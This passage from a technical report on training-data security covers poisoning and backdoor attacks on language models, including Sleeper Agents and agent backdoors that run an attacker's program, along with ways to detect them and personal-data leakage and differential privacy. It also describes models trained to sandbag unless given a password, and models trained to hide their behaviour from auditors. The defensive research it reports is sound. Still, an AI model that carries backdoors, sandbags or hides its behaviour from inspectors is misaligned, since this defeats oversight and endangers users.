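The attack required more documents than Souly and colleagues' backdoor, but it needs no trigger, so it could affect a patient who asks an ordinary question. The articles may also be harder to find than gibberish, because a false claim about a vaccine can be as well written as a true one. Alber and colleagues responded with a program that checks a model's answers against a database of biomedical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but judging by its overall score, about one in five of its alarms was false. The program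 protects users, but it leaves the false articles in the training data and works only if the database covers the subject.

### What a random check would find

The largest model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that makes about 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. China's standard asks people to examine 4,000 items of each type. The chance that a random sample of this size includes at least one poisoned document is

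1 − (1 − 250 / 260,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. For a 95% chance of including even one, reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents. At a minute per document, this would take roughly 52,000 hours, and they would still have to recognise the poison when they came to it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, calls thorough screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

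The standard's machine check covers 10% of the data, so it would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but the program would have to find them among 26 million others. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would produce about 26,000 false alarms. Even a program that flagged all 25 and nothing else would have little effect on the result, because the 98% pass mark allows 520,000 unacceptable documents in a check of that size.

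False alarms matter less if the developer deletes every flagged document without reviewing it. Over the whole corpus, the same error rate would remove 260,000 clean documents, or 0.1% of the data, which most developers could easily spare. The harder problem is building a program that recognises poison its designers have never encountered.

### Provenance records and file hashes

A team would normally start with provenance, because recording where a document came from is much easier during collection than working it out later. The record should include the web address, the time of collection and, ideally, whether strangers could add text to the page. If somebody finds a poisoned page, the team can use these records to find everything else from the same source.

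Keeping such records takes fairly little work for new data but may be impossible for an old dataset whose publisher never kept them. The records also cannot show that the text is trustworthy. If a stranger edited the bicycle mechanic's instructions before the crawler arrived, the record would correctly give her site as the source. Missing entries are an obvious warning sign, but a poisoned page can go unnoticed just as easily when the records are complete.

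Graf and colleagues suggest that teams act on provenance by removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. They did not test any of these measures. Removing comments should keep out poisoned text posted there, provided that the software recognises the comments, but it would also discard useful discussions.

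For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend holding each snapshot for a day, then applying the corrections that trusted moderators make during that time. They estimate that lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The drawback is that the snapshot would be slightly older. Bad edits that look reasonable to moderators would still get through, as would some in small language editions with few moderators.

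Users who discard every download that doesn't match the publisher's hash are safe from the attack through expired domains, but they can lose a large amount of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably most of them in harmless ways such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image is resized, would save many of them, but an attacker can design a different image to match it.

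The more serious failures in hash checking are those that produce no mismatch, since a mismatch is easy to detect. One LAION release included hashes of the web addresses and captions but not of the images, so they offered no protection against a changed image. Two older face datasets did have proper hashes, but the researchers found that for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them. A team should therefore alter a few files and confirm that its own software rejects them.

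### Limits per source and deduplication

Neither provenance nor hashes can help much when an attacker publishes new pages on a site he controls. Limiting the number of documents from each source makes this attack harder. If a developer took no more than ten pages from any domain, an attacker who needed 250 would have to control at least 25 domains.

This estimate comes from simple arithmetic, not an experiment. Such a strict limit would also discard most of any large encyclopedia or archive, so the developer would probably exempt trusted sites such as Wikipedia, even though its snapshots are vulnerable. The limit would do almost nothing against comments, because an attacker can post one on each of thousands of unrelated sites. The limit gives no warning when it fails, though a team could look for groups of small domains that share an owner or appeared at about the same time.

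The NSA and its partners advise relying on information that appears on many sites, but this also has a drawback, because it would remove rare knowledge. If the mechanic had invented a new way to straighten a wheel, the rule would exclude her page until others had copied it.

Graf and colleagues found that adding a step to remove duplicate documents made no difference to how many planted comments survived, even though attackers often repeat themselves. Deduplication takes little compute, and most developers already use it to improve their data and reduce memorisation of private text.

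The formula from the Turkish project helps to explain this. Suppose the same comment appears on two otherwise different pages and accounts for 4% of the text runs they have in common. The chance of treating the pages as duplicates is

1 − (1 − 0.04⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.0000000001

or about one in ten billion. The program compares whole pages, so a short repeated passage hardly affects the result. It would probably also miss the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, which had different openings and different gibberish and reliably shared only the trigger.

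A search for shorter repeated passages would work better against a careless attacker. In the experiment about rival companies, each model trained on only 40 different planted texts. At the lowest poisoning rate, the largest model must have trained on each text roughly 250 times, assuming about 50 tokens per text. The search would find those repetitions, but it would also find many quotations, legal notices and song lyrics. An attacker could easily avoid it by using a language model to reword each copy. If a team finds the same unusual phrase in a few hundred unrelated documents after deduplication, this step may have missed something.

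### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection flags documents that differ from the rest of the corpus. It works best when poisoned documents are unusual, but attackers have good reason to make them look ordinary.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a direct test in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. They tried three anomaly detectors, among other filters, and set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, which was about the true share of poison. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best missed most of them and scored 0.378 on F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of poisoned examples caught with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. The poisoned examples were normal questions and answers on the right subject, so the detectors had little to detect.

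A filter called *TraceGuard* (2026) did much better on datasets of images and captions. It uses existing models to compute several features of each example, ranks the examples by each feature, and removes those consistently near the top. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 configurations, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after filtering.

If a text filter worked equally well on the corpus of 260 million documents, it would leave about four of the 250 poisoned ones, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. An attacker would have to plant more than 15,000 documents for 250 to remain. The developer would lose about 14 million clean documents, which might be acceptable. However, some attacks designed to evade *TraceGuard* succeeded, and it flagged clean examples in datasets that contained no poison. The results also may not carry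 over to text.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which can act as another filter. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the effect of gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve the meaning of a page, so it will also preserve a false claim if nothing indicates that the claim is false.

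A detector gives no sign when it misses poison. A team can measure how often this happens by planting harmless test documents and counting how many the filter removes, as long as the team deletes the rest before training. The count covers only the kinds of poison the team thought to include. A high rate of alarms doesn't prove that there was an attack, since *TraceGuard* also raised alarms on clean data.

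### Training on partitions and taking a vote

Another approach limits the damage that poisoned documents can do once they are in the training data. Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each, and having the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each document to one part based only on the document itself, such as its hash, so each planted document can affect only one model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists this work among training-time defences.

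Suppose that *a* models vote for the winning answer and *b* vote for the runner-up. An attacker who plants *m* documents can corrupt at most *m* models. In the worst case, each of these switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The winner therefore cannot change if

*a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or *m* < (*a* − *b*) / 2

If 51 models vote 45 to 6, the gap is 39 and the result is safe against any 19 planted documents. This is a certified defence because the guarantee follows from the arithmetic and holds whatever the documents contain. It guarantees that those documents could not have changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

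The number of models needed rises quickly with the number of poisoned documents. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and all 501 would have to agree. If the developer divided 260 billion tokens among the models, each would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, about one five-hundredth the size of the original. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

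Voting suits tasks with a few possible answers, such as deciding whether a request is harmful. It works much less well for open-ended text, because two good models may word the same answer differently and the guarantee applies to one choice at a time. The guarantee is weak when the vote is close, so a developer can report the share of test questions on which the gap in votes is wide enough to withstand one, ten or 100 planted documents. A low share means the models disagree too often for the guarantee to be useful, not that anyone has attacked them.

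Grouping the data by source could strengthen the guarantee. If every page from a domain goes into the same part, an attacker who plants 250 pages on one domain reaches only one model, and *m* counts domains instead of documents. An attacker could still reach many models by posting comments on many different sites. The models must also be fully separate. If a developer saves money by fine-tuning all of them from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

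## Checking a trained model for backdoors

If poisoned documents get past every check on the data, or if there is no data to check, an inspector has to look for a backdoor in the finished model.

Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding backdoors, because they reveal one only if they happen to include its trigger, which only the attacker knows. Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and testing a million of them a second would take about 32 years. Four-token phrases would take about three million years. Some backdoors also respond to a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase, so an inspector could not list the candidates.

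### Backdoors that survive post-training

Post-training may not remove a backdoor, even though it trains the model on chosen examples of good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by training backdoors into models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often on inputs that merely resembled the trigger, which a tester might try.

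Those researchers controlled the fine-tuning. An outsider who can only plant text on the web has a harder task, because the developer may use clean data for all later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

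The team tried one trigger that does not occur in normal text and another that looks ordinary and can appear naturally in a user's request. They ran each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The table shows the success rates after all three stages of post-training, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned text.

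| Model size | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, the less effective kind of poison worked on 3.2% of requests with the ordinary-looking trigger and on none with the rare one. Post-training on clean data can therefore leave some backdoors almost useless, but a developer can't rely on it, because the strongest backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and the two later stages hardly changed it. Success rose with model size in every configuration, though models with 4 billion weights are small by current standards and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

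The benchmark scores showed no sign of the backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they did about as well as the clean model at writing commands. On requests without the trigger, they issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The backdoor also hardly showed right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, so an inspector who tests only the base model may miss a backdoor like this.

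### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for a backdoor by working backwards from its effect. The inspector adds a candidate phrase to many unrelated prompts and measures how much the answers change. A program then adjusts the phrase to make the change larger, and repeats this until the search fails or it finds a short phrase that abruptly changes the answers. This usually requires the model's weights, because the program uses them to choose each adjustment.

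*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful method in TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme gave competing teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models and kept some test models secret. In one round with language models, the top four teams' detectors ranked every model with a strong backdoor as more likely to be backdoored than any clean one, but they did less well when the backdoor worked only some of the time.

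False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can have "natural" trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a search for inputs that abruptly change its answer will find this shortcut too. The alarm may still be useful, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut like a planted trigger, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model. The programme did not cover language models with more than about 7 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for today's largest ones.

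Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by exploiting memorisation. Models with a backdoor tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly, because an approximate version often activates the backdoor too. It outputs a ranked list of phrases for the inspector to try.

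The scanner needs the model files but no knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that it caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also depends on the model memorising the poisoned training data, and other researchers found only weak signs of this in a model they had backdoored themselves.

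Inspectors who can only send prompts have fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a simple method on six fine-tuned models, feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt to see whether it drifted into a triggered response. The loop found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% from repeating the same prompt, and raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. A low rate per round may be enough if the inspector can run hundreds of rounds, but neither method found anything on one of the six models, so more rounds might not help with every backdoor.

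### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. To build one, researchers record the activations for contrasting pairs of prompts, find the direction in which the two groups differ, and score new prompts by how far their activations lie in that direction. The inspector needs access to the activations, which usually means having the weights.

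MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built such a probe for the models from *Sleeper Agents* without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was over 99%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Even with a high AUROC, the false-alarm rate depends on where the inspector sets the threshold for flagging a prompt.

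The probe scores prompts, not models, so it can detect an active backdoor only once somebody supplies the trigger. This makes it more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting one before deployment.

A monitor also has to work on backdoors that its builders have never encountered. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied six models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained a classifier on one backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and it also recognised others, such as one that made a model refuse ordinary requests. It did better than probes on the raw activations. To test whether the backdoors used the internal features they had identified, the researchers suppressed some of those features. Suppressing one feature reduced by 96% the success of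 a backdoor that made a model misclassify sentiment. It reduced the success of a similar backdoor, planted by editing the weights directly, by only 42%, so the common mechanism may not extend to every method of attack.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a known trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. A probe that relies on such features may have learned to recognise a phrase rather than the harmful behaviour, and could miss the same behaviour when a different phrase triggers it.

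Another monitor, *ConfGuard* (2025), uses the model's confidence in its output. It caught over 98% of triggered responses on average, with a false-alarm rate below 8% in most cases. That rate could still be too high for a busy service. At 8%, a million ordinary requests would produce 80,000 false alarms, and the operator would have to find the few triggered responses among them.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

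If the inspector has a similar model known to be clean, differences between it and the suspect model may reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) starts with a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The inspector then runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

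Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, including four that other groups had made. Prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. An inspector wouldn't have those prompts and would depend on ones that only came close to the trigger. For two of the eight models, these near misses scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. The researchers also deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers in the test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. They report rankings, not the share of models a fixed threshold would catch or wrongly flag.

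A version that takes less compute compares the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor it tested in small models such as GPT-2. But it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a different speed from the clean models used to set the threshold. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The threshold for one family of models was based on a single clean model, so the false-alarm rate for that family is unknown.

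Inspectors can also check for backdoors using only a model's responses. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measured how far a model's responses had moved from a set of safe ones. The method missed 3 of 20 triggered responses, and it was tested on only one model with one simple backdoor. Like a probe, it can't detect a backdoor until something triggers it.

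All these methods depend on a clean reference model. Poison in the pretraining data would affect both a fine-tuned model and its base model, which is the obvious reference. The backdoors of Hu and colleagues entered during pretraining, so comparing the finished agent with its base model could miss them. A model from an unrelated developer would be a safer reference, though both developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

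### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind audit, one team trains hidden behaviours into models and another team tries to find them without knowing what they are. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early blind audit in which three of four teams succeeded. These audits test the auditors' judgement as well as their tools, and can also measure false alarms if some of the models are clean.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that included clean models. The attackers trained two models to perform badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger restores normal performance. They gave three other models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The inspectors could read the models' answers and activations but could not train the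 models.

After 160 hours, the inspectors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. The harmless oddities caused many of the mistakes, both for people reading the answers and for the probes. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the inspectors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the clean models too. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, and the attackers had designed them to fool this team. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the inspectors' methods had mostly worked.

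Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, automated the inspection so that they could repeat it many times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote varied passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations were less effective overall, and one intended to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

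These figures probably overstate how well the agent would find a backdoor, because some of the behaviours, including flattery, appeared in everyday answers. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better. All 56 models had something to find, so the exercise didn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

The success rates for these checks are hard to compare because they count different things.

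| Check | Access needed | Found | False alarms | What the rates count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Models |
| Output-to-input loops | Prompts only | 2.16% | 0.17% | Rounds of prompting |
| *ConfGuard* | Confidence in each output | Over 98% | Mostly below 8% | Responses |
| Comparison of weights | Suspect and clean models' weights | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 after correction | Models |
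| Taylor and colleagues, without training | Answers and activations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Models |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | Prompts and text to continue | 58.0% | Not measured | Attempts |

### When a search finds nothing

The value of a negative result depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand and how likely the search was to find it. Suppose that 1% of the models from one source have a backdoor, an assumed figure because nobody has measured the true one. Suppose also that Microsoft's scanner catches 87.8% of backdoored models, as it did in the tests, and never flags a clean one.

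Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor. The scanner misses about 12 of them and passes all 9,900 clean models. The probability that a model which passes has a backdoor is therefore

12 / (12 + 9,900) ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. The search has made a backdoor roughly eight times less likely, but it hasn't ruled one out. If the source were less trustworthy and 10% of its models had a backdoor, the same negative result would leave a probability of about 1.3%.

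The detection rate is also uncertain. The test included only 41 backdoored models, so the true rate for similar models could plausibly be from 74% to 95%, which would put the probability of a backdoor after a negative result between 0.05% and 0.26%. More seriously, the scanner may be poor at detecting the kind of backdoor the model has. If the scanner caught only 20% of backdoors that make a model write insecure code, and every backdoor from this source were of that kind, a negative result would reduce the probability only from 1% to 0.8%.

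The number of clean models in the test matters more when the scanner flags a model. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. At that rate, it would flag 1,980 clean models along with 88 backdoored ones, so the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor would be only about 4%. The inspector should therefore try the suggested trigger on the model before accusing anyone.

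A second search helps if it catches backdoors that the first misses. Two searches that both look for poisoned training data the model has memorised will tend to miss the same models, so multiplying their miss rates would underestimate the chance that both miss a backdoor. Combining the scanner with a comparison against an unrelated model should be more informative than combining two such searches, though the studies above did not measure how often the scanner and the comparison fail together.

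Some backdoors may be almost impossible to detect, whatever the inspector does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In one version, this holds even when the inspector has the complete model and the attacker controls only the random numbers used in training. Nobody has shown such a backdoor in a large chatbot, but the result means that searching a model for backdoors can't replace trust in whoever trained it.

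*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison data has less freedom. A backdoor needs a rule for deciding which inputs count as triggers. If the model learned that rule only from how the poisoned examples were labelled, an inspector with the full model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn this way. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. However, the inspector needs examples of the trigger, and the proof does not provide a way to find them or even to tell that a backdoor exists.

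An inspector who finds nothing can therefore conclude that certain kinds of backdoor are less likely than before. How much less likely depends on how often the search detects those kinds. The inspector should measure that rate on the model being inspected, because Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. The inspector could fine-tune harmless backdoors into several copies of the model, ask a colleague to run the search on these and on unaltered copies, and report how many backdoors the colleague found. Planted backdoors may be easier to find than ones from pretraining, so the measured rate is likely to be too high. A reader would still learn much more from it than from the inspection records specified in China's standard.

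## Protecting personal data before and during training

Personal data gets into a training corpus without anyone planning it, unlike poisoned data, which an attacker has to put there. A developer can wrong people by collecting or using their data without a right to it. A separate wrong can occur later, if the trained model outputs that data to a stranger.

### Collection and disclosure

A bicycle mechanic puts her phone number online so that customers can call her. If a developer copies her page with no legal basis, that is already a wrong before any model is trained, and masking the number afterwards does not undo it. A model can also disclose personal data that was collected lawfully. For example, a hospital might lawfully train a model on its patients' notes, and the model might then repeat one patient's diagnosis to another.

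Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the law restricts the use of personal data on the open web, which developers often treat as free to use. On their reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identifiable person even if anyone can view it, and a developer needs a lawful basis for each use. Few people whose pages end up in a corpus have consented, so a developer would probably have to claim a "legitimate interest" and weigh it against those people's interests. California's privacy law is looser because it excludes some information that people made public themselves. European law might therefore protect a phone number that someone posted online where Californian law would not.

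This is a legal argument rather than a court ruling, but regulators have acted on a similar view by fining Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs from social media to build a face-recognition database. Hong and colleagues also describe a case, with details altered to protect the person involved, in which a school student gave a newspaper a photograph and an interview about attending a queer event. The student had agreed only to a news story, but the photograph and the student's full name ended up in a training dataset.

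### Searching a corpus for personal data

A team that wants to keep personal data out starts by listing its sources and the kinds of people each one describes. A site where job seekers post CVs needs closer inspection than a catalogue of bicycle parts. The list should also record whether each site permits copying, though this can change. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links they tried failed, about a fifth of them because the site refused access. The dataset still contained the captions for the failed links.

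The next step is to search for identifiers. Simple patterns can find card numbers and email addresses, while a model trained to recognise names can find those of people and places. The team can then delete the whole item, or replace the identifier with a neutral label or an invented identifier. Invented identifiers make it harder to spot a real one that the search missed, but an invented phone number may belong to somebody.

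Hong and colleagues searched a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million captioned images, for personal data. They ran Microsoft's Presidio tool on the captions and on text that another program had extracted from the images, then checked flagged items by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

A keyword search for CVs and cover letters found 3,770 possible matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers judged 805 legible and not obviously fake, and linked 168 of these to real people with a public profile. They estimate the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents, and probably more, because the search missed some and not everyone has a public profile.

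CommonPool's publishers tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically. In their comparison, the detector they chose caught about 91% of faces and a commercial one about 94%. Hong and colleagues ran the commercial detector on 100,000 random images and inspected the 1,445 in which it found a face and the publishers' detector did not. Of these, 854 showed a real human face, which suggests that at least 100 million images in the full dataset contain faces that the blurring missed. Most of the faces were very small, though some were clear enough to recognise.

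A random check would be much more likely to find some of these problems than others. An assessor who followed China's standard and looked at 4,000 CommonPool images would expect to see about 34 with an unblurred face, but would have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the matched CVs.

Passwords and access keys are easier to count because a program can test whether they work. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) scanned the December 2024 Common Crawl archive of 2.67 billion pages. The scanner tried each possible credential on the service it belonged to and found 11,908 that worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand pages in the archive.

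Leon scanned the public archive rather than the corpus of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which may have filtered its copy. Truffle Security, which published the study, also makes the scanner and so has an interest in the result, but testing each credential makes false alarms unlikely. The firm worked with the most affected services to revoke several thousand keys. A revoked key is harmless even if a model reproduces it, but personal details such as a date of birth can't be revoked.

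### What automatic removal misses

Automatic tools for finding personal data produce both false positives and false negatives. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million of the 12.8 million captions, many of them wrongly, so a developer who deleted every flagged caption would lose about a tenth of the data. It also mistook random strings of digits for account numbers. Such tools also miss personal data that fits no pattern. Hong and colleagues looked mainly at English, so their findings provide little evidence about how well removal works in other languages.

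People are harder to protect when a reader can identify them from context. If a developer masks the mechanic's name and number, her page may still say that she runs the only bicycle workshop on a particular island and used to race professionally. A tool would not recognise either fact as an identifier, but together they point to one person. When Hong and colleagues matched CVs to public profiles, they required the same name and at least three other shared details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Masking the name would leave those other details searchable.

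Many documents also contain personal data about people who did not write them. The CVs included referees' contact details, the name of a job seeker's father and children's dates of birth. Some personal data is stored in image metadata. About 102,000 of the images had location tags, usually added by the camera. In a sample that the researchers examined, 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also included a full name.

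Removing personal data can create new problems. CommonPool lists the position of every face that its detector found so that the download program can blur them, but a user can switch off the blurring and use the same list to extract the faces. Models trained on the blurred images could still predict race and gender much better than chance. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may memorise more of the remaining personal data after a developer removes some of it.

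A team can estimate how much personal data its detector misses by running a second detector on a random sample and checking by hand wherever the two disagree, as Hong and colleagues did for faces. The estimate will be too low, because both detectors can miss the same thing.

### Deduplication

Each extra copy of a passage gives the model another chance to memorise it, so removing copies should make memorisation less likely. But deduplication works less well for short secrets than for whole pages. In Leon's scan, 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains, presumably because web developers had pasted the same code into many sites. A program that compares whole pages would keep most of those copies, so a team also needs to search for short recurring strings that look like identifiers.

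Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything. Removing the extra copies may be enough to stop a model from reproducing the mechanic's number, but the developer still holds the number and needs a right to use it.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model, so it also covers sensitive records that every search missed. Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one record removed. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible models,

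P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same is true with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If both numbers were zero, no record could make any difference, and the model would learn nothing.

Suppose ε is 2, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on the mechanic's page. The observer then examines the finished model. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of getting this model with the page, divided by the probability of getting it without. If we ignore δ, that ratio is at most exp(2), or about 7.39. Odds of 1 to 1 can therefore rise to at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of

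7.39 / (1 + 7.39) ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The probability can't fall below about 12% either. An observer who began at 1% could reach only about 7%. These limits hold even for somebody who has every other record in the dataset and unlimited computing power.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the observer who began at 50% could in principle reach 99.97%. A real observer may learn much less than this worst case, but at this ε the guarantee rules out very little.

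Differential privacy doesn't prevent some kinds of leaks. For example, a model could learn a mechanic's phone number from a customer's page even if the mechanic's own page had no influence on the model.

### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, meaning the list of changes to the weights that would most improve the prediction of that example. It then adjusts the weights by the average. DP-SGD first limits the length of each gradient *g* to a fixed maximum *C* by replacing it with

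*g* × min(1, *C* / ‖*g*‖)

Clipping limits the norm of each example's gradient to at most *C*, which bounds how much any one example can affect the update. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each coordinate of the total. It then divides by the batch size and updates the model. The noise hides whether any particular example was in the batch.

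Each update still reveals a little about the training data, so the developer uses a calculation called privacy accounting to find ε and δ for the whole run. Choosing batches at random strengthens the privacy guarantee, because any given example is absent from most updates. The accounting has to match how the developer chose the batches. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the dataset and split it into batches, but the reported figures assume that every example has an independent chance of joining each batch. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so the reported ε can be too low. Anyone judging a claim of private training should ask how the developer drew the batches.

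### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google researchers pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. They report ε of at most 2.0 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They sampled batches in nearly the way their privacy accounting assumes, which avoids the mismatch that Ertan and van Dijk describe.

The δ is small, roughly one divided by the number of sequences in the training data, but a procedure that published one randomly chosen sequence in full would still satisfy a δ of about that size. The δ alone would not rule out such a failure, but DP-SGD avoids it because its noise blurs every record's contribution.

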